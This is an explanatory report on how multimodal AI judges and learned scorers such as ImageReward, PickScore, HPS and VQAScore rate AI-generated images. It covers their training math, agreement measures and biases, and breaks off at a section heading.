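# Biases of Multimodal AI Judges and Learned Preference Scorers in Rating Generated Images

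## How machines rate generated images, and how their ratings are checked

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Midjourney and OpenAI's GPT-Image are AI models that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single prompt can produce any number of images, some good and some bad. In *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025) name distorted main subjects and mismatches between image and text as two common faults. Prompt faithfulness is how closely an image matches its prompt.

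Rating images by hand is slow and expensive. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) built a test set of human comparisons by paying professional annotators $85 an hour. They collected about 17,700 individual judgments and kept 3,000 usable pairs from them. AI models therefore do much of the rating now, and developers use the ratings in three ways.

Machine ratings are most visibly used to compare generators. Developers run the same prompts through several generators, rate the results and publish the averages. A generator's rank can depend heavily on the rater. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) compared six generators using four automatic raters and a group of people. On prompts for photographic images, people gave FLUX.1 the highest mark of the six. CLIPScore, an early measure of the match between image and text, gave it the lowest, and GPT-4o placed it third, behind Midjourney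 and Ideogram.

Researchers also use machine ratings to produce training and test data. A preference pair is two images for the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. An automatic rater can supply these labels instead of people, or select which pairs people see. Hu and colleagues ran nine AI raters over their candidate pairs and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, since easy pairs do little to distinguish raters. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o write scored evaluations and trained a smaller model on them.

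Finally, a rating can serve as the reward in training. The generator makes images, the rater scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make more images like those that scored well. *MammothModa2* (2025) used a weighted mix of several raters, including a program that reads any text in the image and compares it with the text requested. A milder version keeps the best of several attempts without changing the generator. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-5 pick the best of eight FLUX images for each prompt, FLUX's score on a separate test of prompt faithfulness rose from 73% to 79%.

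### Judges and scorers

Two kinds of model rate generated images. A multimodal judge, or judge, is a general-purpose model that reads both text and images, such as GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro, and that someone prompts to rate or compare images. A learned scorer, or scorer, takes a prompt and an image and returns only a number. The main scorers in this report are ImageReward, PickScore, the HPS (Human Preference Score) series and VQAScore. The first three are preference-trained scorers, which means they learned from people's choices between images. VQAScore instead uses the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

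Scorers tend to be smaller than judges. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, list ImageReward at 478 million parameters, PickScore at 986 million and HPS version 2.1 at 2 billion, though VQAScore has 11 billion. They also argue that judges with long instructions require too much computation for use in training, where the rater has to score many images. That objection is somewhat weaker now that Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, have trained a generator using rewards from an 8-billion-parameter judge.

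A judge is costly but flexible. Its user can tell it to check hands in one evaluation and lettering in another, and can ask it for reasons. A preference-trained scorer applies one fixed, unwritten standard of a good image, learned from its training data. Kao and colleagues argue that people usually write a judge's criteria by hand, with no guarantee that the criteria match what other people like.

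### What a judge does

In pointwise judging, the simplest arrangement, the judge rates one image at a time. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (2024) includes a complete pointwise instruction for GPT-4o-mini. The model receives the prompt and the image, and must think step by step about how well they match, then return an explanation of fewer than 20 words and a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the image is unrelated to the prompt, 3 means it has the right object but not the requested attribute, and 5 means it has both. In the instruction's worked example, an image of a red apple on a tree scores 3 because the apple lacks the spots requested in the prompt.

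In pairwise judging, the judge receives two images for the same prompt and chooses one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. *MJ-Bench* (2024) has its judges analyse both images in words before they choose. Hu and colleagues show the judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the images, because judges tend to favour an image for being shown first or second (position bias). A judge can also rank a batch of images at once, but most of the evidence concerns single images and pairs.

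More elaborate procedures split the rating into steps. Tu and colleagues illustrate theirs with the prompt "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car". GPT-4o first extracts what to check: a cat, a car, their colours and number, and the relation "standing on". It turns these into questions, writes a caption of the image, and answers each question from the image and the caption. It then compares the answers with the prompt and scores them from 0 to 10. The comparison comes last because a model asked to do everything at once may answer that the cat is "black" simply because that word is in the prompt. In the example, the appearance of the cat and car scores 9, their attributes 10 and their relation 9, for an overall score of 9.5.

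In the same example, GPT-4o captions the cat as *sitting* on the hood but writes in its answer to the relation question that the cat "indeed stands" there, and that answer scores 9. Splitting a task into steps makes such contradictions visible in the record but does not prevent them.

### VIEScore and the use of sub-scores

*VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to get more careful ratings from a judge by splitting the rating into sub-scores. The judge, GPT-4V at first and GPT-4o in the version published in 2024, gives sub-scores from 0 to 10 under two headings. Semantic consistency measures how well the image matches the prompt. Perceptual quality has two sub-scores, one for naturalness (shadows, lighting, sense of distance) and one for freedom from defects such as blurred faces or odd body parts. The lowest sub-score under each heading becomes the score for that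 heading, and the overall score is the square root of the product of the two heading scores.

If an image gets 9 for following the prompt, 8 for naturalness and 4 for defects, its perceptual quality is 4, the lower of the last two marks, and its overall score is √(9 × 4) = 6. A plain average of the three marks would be 7. A single serious flaw therefore lowers the score more than it would lower an average, and an image that ignores its prompt altogether scores 0, however beautiful it is.

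To rate perceptual quality, the judge receives the image without the prompt or any other input. Ku and colleagues tested this choice on image editing by measuring the Spearman correlation between GPT-4V's quality scores and people's. Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the images. The correlation was 0.43 when GPT-4V received the image alone and 0.23 when it also received the inputs. The extra inputs seem to have interfered with its quality ratings.

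Across seven image generation and editing tasks, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.40, while human raters correlated with one another at 0.45. GPT-4o looks close to human level partly because the human raters agreed so little with one another. On plain text-to-image generation, it did as well as people on semantic consistency (0.50 for both) but worse on perceptual quality (0.25 against 0.36).

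*VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer general models on a mixed set of generated and edited images. The correlation with human scores was only 0.44 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.49 for Gemini-3-Flash. The paper's own model, trained to give scores and mark faulty regions on a 16 × 16 grid, reached 0.60, but it had the advantage that the test images came from the same sources as its training data. The earlier study used different images, so these figures do not show whether judges improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6.

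### Measuring agreement with people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a judge or scorer picks the image people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. A scorer rates each image separately, and the one with the higher score counts as its choice. Two decisions behind this measure can change the result considerably.

The measured accuracy of pointwise judges, which rate images one at a time, depends on how ties are counted, because these judges often give both images the same mark. Kao and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2 and found 70.8% accuracy when it compared the images directly. When it rated them one at a time, accuracy was 36.6% with ties counted as errors and 62.1% with each tie counted as half a success. Those two figures imply that about half the pairs were tied and that the judge agreed with people on about 75%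 of the rest. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports pointwise accuracy over non-tied pairs only. *Generation Navigator* (2026) also excludes ties, counting any difference below 0.3 points as a tie, and reports 70.3% agreement with people.

The choice of test pairs matters just as much. Hu and colleagues removed pairs that AI raters found easy, which lowers accuracy. They also removed pairs on which the human annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. On the remaining text-to-image pairs, annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time, far more often than people would on randomly selected pairs.

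Where people have given marks instead of choices, researchers usually report Pearson correlation. For machine scores x and human scores y it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), PickScore correlated with people's overall ratings at 0.498 and GPT-4o at 0.461. Squaring the first figure gives about 0.25, so a straight-line fit on PickScore accounts for a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. Pearson correlation makes it possible to compare raters with quite different scales. It is also blind to generosity: a judge that adds two points to every image gets the same r as one that does not.

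Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). A judge that agrees with people on 60% of pairs, where chance gives 50%, has a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher when the judge and the people favor the same side. If each chooses the left-hand image 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by chance, and 60% agreement then gives a kappa of −0.25.

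Measured agreement can be low. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) compared three AI judges on choices between two images. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 agreed 62.28% of the time, for a kappa of 0.24, and the two pairings that involved Qwen3 had kappas of 0.06 and −0.02. Yet all three judges ranked the same system first overall and the same one last. Ku and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4V with people. Its scores for single text-to-image results had a correlation of only 0.46 with human scores, but its ranking of five generators matched the human ranking except for one swap of two adjacent generators.

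Random errors on single images largely cancel when averaged over hundreds of images, so a noisy rater can still rank generators well. Averaging does not remove errors that always lean the same way, however many images are included. The same model may also reach different verdicts in different judging formats. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4V's pairwise and single-image verdicts on generated images agreed only 41.43% of the time. *FairJudge* (2026) still describes such conflicts as a common and little-studied failure of AI judges.

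### Wrong by what standard?

All these measures treat some human verdict as correct, but people give those verdicts in answer to different questions. In the black cat example, one image could be a flat, dull picture of the cat standing on the hood, and another a lovely picture at sunset in which the cat is sitting.

The dull picture matches the prompt better, and this is close to a matter of fact. The average rater's taste is a different standard, and most people shown both pictures might well choose the sunset. A third standard is what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. They may not have cared whether the cat stood or sat, or they may have needed a standing cat for a children's book.

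Data sets mix these standards in different proportions. Hu and colleagues' annotators mark each image for faithfulness to the prompt and for quality, then give an overall preference, but the published accuracies measure agreement with the overall preference only. Gemini 3 Pro matched that preference on 74.4% of text-to-image pairs, but this figure doesn't show how many of the misses were misread prompts and how many were differences of taste. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that PickScore learned from choices by users of image generators, and ImageReward from comparisons by expert annotators. PickScore's data should therefore be closer to what prompt writers want, and ImageReward's closer to the taste of third parties. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Omni-Reward* that fixed preference pairs cannot capture the variety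 of personal preferences, and the low agreement among Ku and colleagues' human raters gives that view some support.

A rater is biased, and not just unreliable, when its errors lean in one direction, and what counts as an error depends on which of these standards is used. Position bias is an error by all of them, since the order of two images has no bearing on the prompt, on anyone's taste or on the writer's wishes. A preference for beauty can be an error by one standard and not by another. A scorer that picks the sunset misjudges which image fits the prompt, but it may agree with the average rater, and whether it agrees with the writer depends on who the writer was.

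## How ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and VQAScore compute a score

ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series all use the same mathematics to turn preference pairs into a score for a single image. They differ in the underlying model and in the question that annotators answered. VQAScore uses no preference data.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every competitor in a series of contests a strength, r. The chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For images A and B made from the same prompt,

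P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

Training runs this calculation backwards. Researchers know which image won and need a model that produces suitable scores. For each preference pair, the scorer rates both images, and the training algorithm adjusts the scorer's parameters to lower the loss

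loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.13 if the winning image scores two points higher, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the winning image scores two points lower. Pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore change it very little. The PickScore and HPSv2 papers instead describe their loss as the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between predicted and actual choices. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that the two losses are the same for pairs with a clear winner.

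The loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every image for a castle prompt would not change the loss, so nothing in the training makes a score of 21 for a castle mean the same as 21 for a cat. Researchers can still compare generators by their average scores on a shared list of prompts, because any such offset affects every generator equally.

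### ImageReward

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection from Stable Diffusion users. The team picked 10,000 of its 1.8 million prompts, chosen to differ as much as possible, each with four to nine images. Raters from a professional annotation company worked for two months and produced usable annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 preference pairs.

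Annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the prompt, for its fidelity and overall, and ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies. The overall rating reflected how happy they would be to receive the image from an AI assistant. They then ranked all the images for the prompt by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. Nine images ranked this way yield 32 preference pairs, because four of the 36 possible pairs are tied.

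The written instructions define three criteria: match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. When these conflict, the rule for most tasks is that "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment", except when an image clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse on the other two. Fidelity is mainly about whether things have the right shape, such as whether Spider-Man has two legs. But it also includes some judgment of beauty, since its top mark is described as "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures".

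ImageReward is built on BLIP, a model already trained to relate images to text. Xu and colleagues used a version that combines the prompt and the image early, through a mechanism called cross-attention. As the model processes each word, it draws on the parts of the image relevant to that word. A small neural network then reduces the result to one number. The model soon began to memorise its training pairs, so the researchers froze 70% of its layers and trained only the rest.

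ImageReward's scores have an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1, so a score of 1 is well above average and −1 well below. On held-out pairs, it chose the annotators' preferred image 65.1% of the time, about as often as two of the annotators agreed with each other (65.3%).

### PickScore

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a public web app to collect choices from the people who wrote the prompts, because hired raters do not know what a prompt's writer had in mind. A user typed a prompt, received two images and clicked on one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. The training set contains 583,747 choices from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts.

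The app gave no criteria. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes its instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." One user could choose the image with the right number of objects, while another could ignore the number and choose the more striking picture. The data also record who made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to learn separate preferences for the 631 most active users. PickScore takes only the prompt and the image as input, so it gives an image the same score for every user.

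PickScore is a modified version of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images on the web to tell which caption belongs to which image. CLIP has two separate parts, or encoders. One converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts an image into a list of the same length. When a text and an image belong together, the two lists should point in similar directions. The score for prompt x and image y is the scaled dot product

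s(x, y) = T · [E_txt(x) · E_img(y)]

where E_txt(x) and E_img(y) are the embeddings and T is a constant that the model learns. CLIP scales each embedding to length 1, so the part in brackets is the cosine of the angle between them. Training on the users' choices turned the embeddings of preferred images towards those of their prompts. It took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. For a tie, the training target was a 50% chance for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

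Suppose PickScore gives two images for the same prompt 21.4 and 20.9. The difference is 0.5, and

σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 1/(1 + 0.607) ≈ 0.62

so the scores imply about a 62% chance that a user would prefer the first image. The 21.4 is not a mark out of 100, and on its own it means little. If T were 100, the two cosines would be 0.214 and 0.209, a difference of only 0.005. Gaps of this size do occur between quite different pictures: Mannering and colleagues report scores of 20.52 and 20.03 for two generated portraits, the higher one for the more attractive face.

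PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on its own test set, against 68.0% for human raters, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. The scoring gave half a point when either the prediction or the user's answer was a tie, which raised the accuracy of random guessing to 56.8%. The human raters were friends and colleagues of the researchers and had to guess what strangers had wanted, so the result means that PickScore predicts a prompt writer's choice slightly better than an outsider can.

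### HPSv2

The first Human Preference Score was trained on about 25,000 choices made on the Discord channel of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Its successor, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), started from the same large version of CLIP as PickScore and used the same kind of formula and loss; the main changes were to the data.

Wu and colleagues were worried about biased prompts. In DiffusionDB, 28.5% of prompts contain the word "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and 15.0% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A generator whose training data lacked these words cannot respond to them properly. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences without such style words, and added captions of ordinary photographs. They also found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic came from prompts that recurred more than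 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues had dealt with this by giving less weight to examples from frequent prompts.

The data set contains 798,090 choices on 433,760 images. In the training portion, one annotator ranked four images for each of 107,515 prompts, which gives six pairs per prompt. The images came from four generators (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion) and also included some real photographs. The 57 annotators had no special training in art.

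The instructions ask annotators to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", putting the more attractive and better-made image first even when the other matches the prompt better. In one example, the prompt is "A cat with two horns on its head." One image gives the cat elf-like ears where the horns should be, and the other is blurred and badly deformed. The instructions rank the image with the ears first. Annotators should rely more on the prompt only when the images are about equally appealing.

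That ruling is reasonable for a badly deformed image, but the rule also covers milder cases, and HPSv2 learned from the results. Two of Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that it learned mostly about how images look. When they trained only CLIP's text encoder and left its image encoder unchanged, accuracy on their test set fell from 83.3% to 78.4%. When they trained only the image encoder, it fell by just 0.4 points. An older aesthetics predictor, which rates an image without its prompt, reached 76.8% on the same test, ahead of ImageReward at 74.0%. The test pairs mix strong generators with weak ones, so in many of them the better image is obvious without the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, whose generators were closer in quality, Kirstain and colleagues found the same predictor no better than guessing.

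The published HPSv2 score is the cosine multiplied by 100. In the original paper, average scores for 20 generators run from about 23 to 28. Other papers often leave out the multiplication and report values such as 0.27.

Scorers with similar formulas can imply very different levels of confidence about the same pair of images. For the two portraits that PickScore separated by 0.49 points, Mannering and colleagues report scores of 0.30 and 0.26 from HPSv2.1, a later release, and 0.79 and 0.51 from ImageReward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, PickScore's gap implies a 62% preference for the first portrait and ImageReward's implies 57%. If HPSv2.1's scores are also multiplied by 100, their gap becomes about 4 points, which implies roughly 98%. All three scorers rate the first portrait higher, but adding up the reported scores gives PickScore the most influence and HPSv2.1 the least, even though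 HPSv2.1's preference may be the strongest.

### HPSv3

In HPSv3, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It is the same kind of model as the multimodal judges, but HPSv3 adds a small network that converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and image into a score, instead of having the model generate text.

Ma and colleagues' new data set contains 1.17 million comparisons on 1.08 million images, from generators as recent as FLUX.1-dev. It also includes 57,759 photographs from the internet, meant to show the scorer what very good images look like. They selected these photographs with an aesthetics model, keeping the top 10% in each category. They trained that model themselves because they found that the widely used open one strongly favoured oil paintings. The final training mix has about 1.5 million pairs,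 including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 150,000 from choices by Midjourney users.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with at least 95% confidence in the result. Annotators were told to weigh fineness of detail, text, artistry, aesthetics "and other dimensions", then pick the image they preferred. The instructions also included the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation". The paper elsewhere lists match with the prompt as one of three criteria, but this wording discourages annotators from relying on it.

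HPSv3 also changes the Bradley-Terry calculation. The network produces an average score and a spread for each image, and the predicted preference is the sigmoid of the score difference, averaged over the possible scores of both images. With no spread, a two-point lead means an 88% chance of winning. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the same lead means only about a 73% chance. A large spread thus moves the prediction closer to 50% on doubtful pairs, so a mistaken label does less damage in training. The change raised accuracy modestly, from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs and from 76.3% to 76.9% on the new data set's test pairs.

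The larger model mattered more, but only with the new data. When both were trained on the full mix, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 76.9% on the new test pairs and a CLIP version scored 63.5%. But when Ma and colleagues trained the large model on Pick-a-Pic alone, it scored 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test, about the same as PickScore's 70.5%. When they trained it on ImageReward's data alone, it scored 65.5% on ImageReward's test, compared with 65.1% for ImageReward itself. It seems a better model could learn little more from the older data sets, probably because people's choices in them are so inconsistent.

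HPSv3 scores have a wider range than those of the CLIP-based scorers. Its average scores for 11 generators run from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, with FLUX.1-dev at 10.43.

### VQAScore

VQAScore measures only whether an image matches its prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, place the prompt inside a fixed question and give it, with the image, to a model that answers questions about images. For the cat from the previous section, the question would be: Does this figure show "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car"? Please answer yes or no. The score is

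VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question)

A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. VQAScore is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to "Yes" at the start of its answer. This works with any question-answering model that makes its probabilities available, and Lin and colleagues tried several. These models belong to the same family as the multimodal judges. VQAScore can separate two images whose probabilities are 0.95 and 0.70, whereas a judge asked the same question would write "yes" for both and they would tie.

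This training does not use people's preferences between images. Lin and colleagues' own model, CLIP-FlanT5, joins CLIP's image encoder to Google's language model FlanT5. It was trained on 665,000 examples from public question-answering data sets. They chose FlanT5 because it lets the question influence how the model processes the image. In many similar models, the image comes first, so the words that follow cannot change how the model represents it.

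VQAScore can also be used to select images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) generated up to nine candidates for each prompt and kept the one with the highest VQAScore, which raised people's ratings of how well the images matched their prompts.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model trained to choose between fixed answers such as "yes" and "no" has trouble with images that differ only slightly in quality, since both may deserve the same answer. Their own scorer, like HPSv3, uses a vision-language model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. This distinguishes images more finely, but it requires preference data, and the scorer learns whatever preferences that data reflects.

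### Likely blind spots

The CLIP-based scorers, PickScore and HPSv2, probably handle word order and relations between objects badly. CLIP's text encoder tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", an example from Lin and colleagues. This is largely a result of CLIP's original training, which required it to pick the right caption for a photograph from a batch of unrelated ones. Recognizing a horse and some grass is usually enough to do that. CLIP also compresses the whole image into one embedding before comparing it with the prompt, so it cannot go back to check whether the cat or the car is black. Training on preferences corrects these weaknesses only if many pairs depend on such details, and few probably do.

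ImageReward's cross-attention and HPSv3's vision-language model relate words to image regions, so in principle they should have less trouble telling apart captions that use the same words in different arrangements. But when Lin and colleagues tested ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 on Winoground, which is built from such captions, all three matched images to captions less often than random guessing would.

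CLIP's input limits also discard information. The version behind HPSv2 accepts images of 224 × 224 pixels and texts of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 image to that size leaves about one pixel in 21, which can erase small lettering or an extra finger. Seventy-seven tokens is perhaps 55 words of English. The prompts that *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) selected from real users' requests average about 430 words, so most of such a prompt would never reach the scorer. HPSv3 works with larger images, of 448 × 448 pixels, but that is still a large reduction.

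Every preference-trained scorer, whatever its underlying model, also combines beauty and faithfulness to the prompt in a single number, which doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose a prompt asks for a standing cat, and 70% of people prefer a lovely sunset with a sitting cat to a dull picture with a standing cat. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the sunset scores ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher, even though it is less faithful to the prompt. Ban and colleagues criticise preference scorers in general for mixing the two qualities, and argue that PickScore mainly captures aesthetic appeal.

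PickScore probably responds to the prompt as well as to beauty. Kirstain and colleagues had PickScore and an aesthetics predictor each pick the best of 100 images for each prompt. PickScore's choice matched the prompt better in 90.5% of cases, as measured by ordinary CLIP. But they also noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a prettier image at the expense of the prompt, and a user cannot tell from the score when this has happened.

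The annotators' instructions affect how much beauty counts. Pick-a-Pic asked for personal preference, HPSv2's instructions put appeal ahead of the prompt, and HPSv3's told annotators not to judge by the prompt alone. ImageReward's stressed correctness most, but also ranked the prompt below fidelity. Mannering and colleagues tested 47 people and found that attractive faces had a smaller advantage, but still had one, when the instruction asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. Wording therefore explains only part of the advantage, and a scorer trained on judgments made under more neutral instructions would still learn some of its annotators' tastes.

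HPSv3's strict filtering may also leave the scorer with little training in how to weigh beauty against faithfulness to the prompt. People are most likely to disagree when one image is prettier and the other more faithful, and a 95% threshold tends to remove those pairs. The newly annotated pairs that remain would mainly train the scorer to recognise clear winners. The pairs from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, which Ma and colleagues sampled at random, may partly make up for the missing ones.

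VQAScore has nearly the opposite weaknesses. Its question is only about whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so a picture of a black cat on a white car can still deserve a "Yes" if it is blurred or the cat has five legs. The score also depends on what the underlying model can perceive. If the model cannot count seven birds, the probability it assigns to "Yes" will be unreliable for any prompt that specifies seven. Nor is the score the share of the prompt that the image satisfies. An image that gets 29 of 30 requested details right does not, strictly speaking, show what the prompt describes, and the formula does not determine whether it should score 0.9 or 0.1.

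## One set of images rated by people, GPT-4o and four scorers

Agreement figures from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own images and human raters. Rishab Parthasarathy, Jasmine Collins and Cory Stephenson avoided this problem in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* by running five judges and four scorers on one set of image pairs that people had also rated. The paper appeared at AAAI in March 2026, but its judges date from 2024. They are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's open model Pixtral 12B. The scorers are PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and VQAScore.

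### How people and models rated the pairs

The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public list for testing image generators, with entries such as "a tiger standing by some flowers". The paper reports using 14 open generators, though its appendix lists 15. Most are versions of Stable Diffusion or models built on it. All made images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with the same settings, which suits some generators better than others. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, was trained on images half as wide and tends to repeat its subject at larger sizes. Some pairs therefore probably compare a good image with an obviously broken one.

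More than 40 AI researchers each rated about 30 pairs of images, which implies roughly 1,200 pairs, since only one person rated each pair. They compared the two images on six attributes and overall, using a five-level scale from "image 1 significantly better" through "equal" to "image 2 significantly better". They could mark an attribute as not relevant.

Some of the attributes have narrower or wider meanings than their names suggest:

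- Aesthetics: which image is "aesthetically better".
- Composition: the location and number of things the prompt asked for.
- Object adherence: whether the requested objects are there.
- Style: stylistic and colour details.
- Artifacts: sparkles or unrendered patches, but not deformed objects.
- Anatomy: the shape of bodies and of objects, including missing parts.

The judges received the prompt, both images and the definition of one attribute, and answered on the same five-level scale. They had to give the verdict before explaining it, so unlike the judges in MJ-Bench, they could not reason in writing first. The paper does not mention showing each pair in both orders, so position bias may have added to their errors.

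Each pair had only one rater, so the main data cannot show how often two people would agree on the same pair. Parthasarathy and colleagues checked agreement indirectly in two ways. First, they grouped the ratings by generator and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, which was well above zero for every attribute. Second, they converted the overall ratings into Elo scores, which rank competitors by wins and losses as in chess. These correlated at 0.87 with the Elo scores on ImgSys, a larger public site where people compare generators. Both checks show that the raters tended to favour the same generators as other people, but it is much easier for people to agree on generators than on individual pairs.

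In a third, more informative check, college students rated a subset of the pairs. Their ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.70. This reduces the concern that AI researchers have unusual taste because they are used to looking for generators' mistakes. Students don't represent the general public either, but their agreement with the researchers provides a human standard to compare the models against.

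### Overall agreement

The table lists each model's agreement with people's overall ratings.

| Rater | Kind | Pearson correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | scorer | 0.498 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 0.461 | 0.176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 0.407 | 0.140 |
| HPSv2 | scorer | 0.398 | 0.133 |
| ImageReward | scorer | 0.398 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | judge | 0.362 | 0.071 |
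| VQAScore | scorer | 0.356 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4o-mini | judge | 0.286 | 0.063 |
| Pixtral 12B | judge | 0.140 | 0.045 |

PickScore has the highest correlation and GPT-4o the highest kappa. The two measures can rank judges differently because correlation can be high when ratings are close but not identical, while kappa in its basic form counts only exact matches. Suppose people rate six pairs of images −2, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 on a scale from −2 to 2, and a judge rates them −1, −1, −2, 2, 1 and 1. The judge prefers the same image as the people in every pair, and the correlation is 0.82. But it never chooses the same level as they do, so its kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance. The paper does not state which form of kappa it uses, but kappas this far below the correlations suggest the basic one.

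Exact matching favours GPT-4o, which answered on the same five-level scale as the people. For PickScore and the other scorers, the paper gives a rule only for which image wins, not for whether it wins slightly or significantly. If the scorers' verdicts had only two levels, they could never match a human "equal". The order of Gemini 1.5 Flash and VQAScore also reverses between the two columns, but VQAScore does better on kappa even though it is a scorer, so the answer format cannot be the whole explanation.

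PickScore, despite its small size, seems to have done about as well as GPT-4o. Their correlations differ by about 0.04, roughly the margin of error on each with about 1,200 pairs, and their kappas differ by even less, so neither lead is secure. The generators may have helped PickScore, since it learned largely from images made by Stable Diffusion models.

All the kappas are very low. If people and GPT-4o each used the five levels equally often, they would agree by chance on 20% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.176 would mean exact agreement on 34% (0.20 + 0.176 × 0.80). In a guide to measuring agreement between raters in health research, McHugh reports that kappas from 0.01 to 0.20 are usually read as "none to slight" agreement, and advises little confidence in results below 0.60. The 0.60 threshold is for medical data, where errors can harm patients, and is probably too strict for matters of taste.

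The students are a fairer comparison. Their lowest kappa with the researchers, 0.34, is almost twice GPT-4o's, and their lowest correlation, 0.75, is far above PickScore's 0.498. This counts against the paper's conclusions that judges and scorers "align well with humans" and can match human performance at overall rating. The judges and scorers agree with people more often than chance, but much less than two people agreed with each other.

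Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings, since one person's rating only partly reflects what people in general think. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.75, a model that perfectly predicted their shared opinion would correlate with either person's ratings at about √0.75 ≈ 0.87. Measuring against this maximum instead of 1 still leaves most of the shortfall unexplained.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also conclude that scorers can beat general models "given enough human preference data". VQAScore is a poor example of this, because it uses no preference data and its correlation was slightly lower than Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Its correlation of 0.356 is still notable for a measure designed only to check whether an image matches the prompt. Weak generators probably miss more of the prompt and also make uglier pictures, so checking the match to the prompt partly checks how good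 the picture looks.

### Which qualities go with the overall rating

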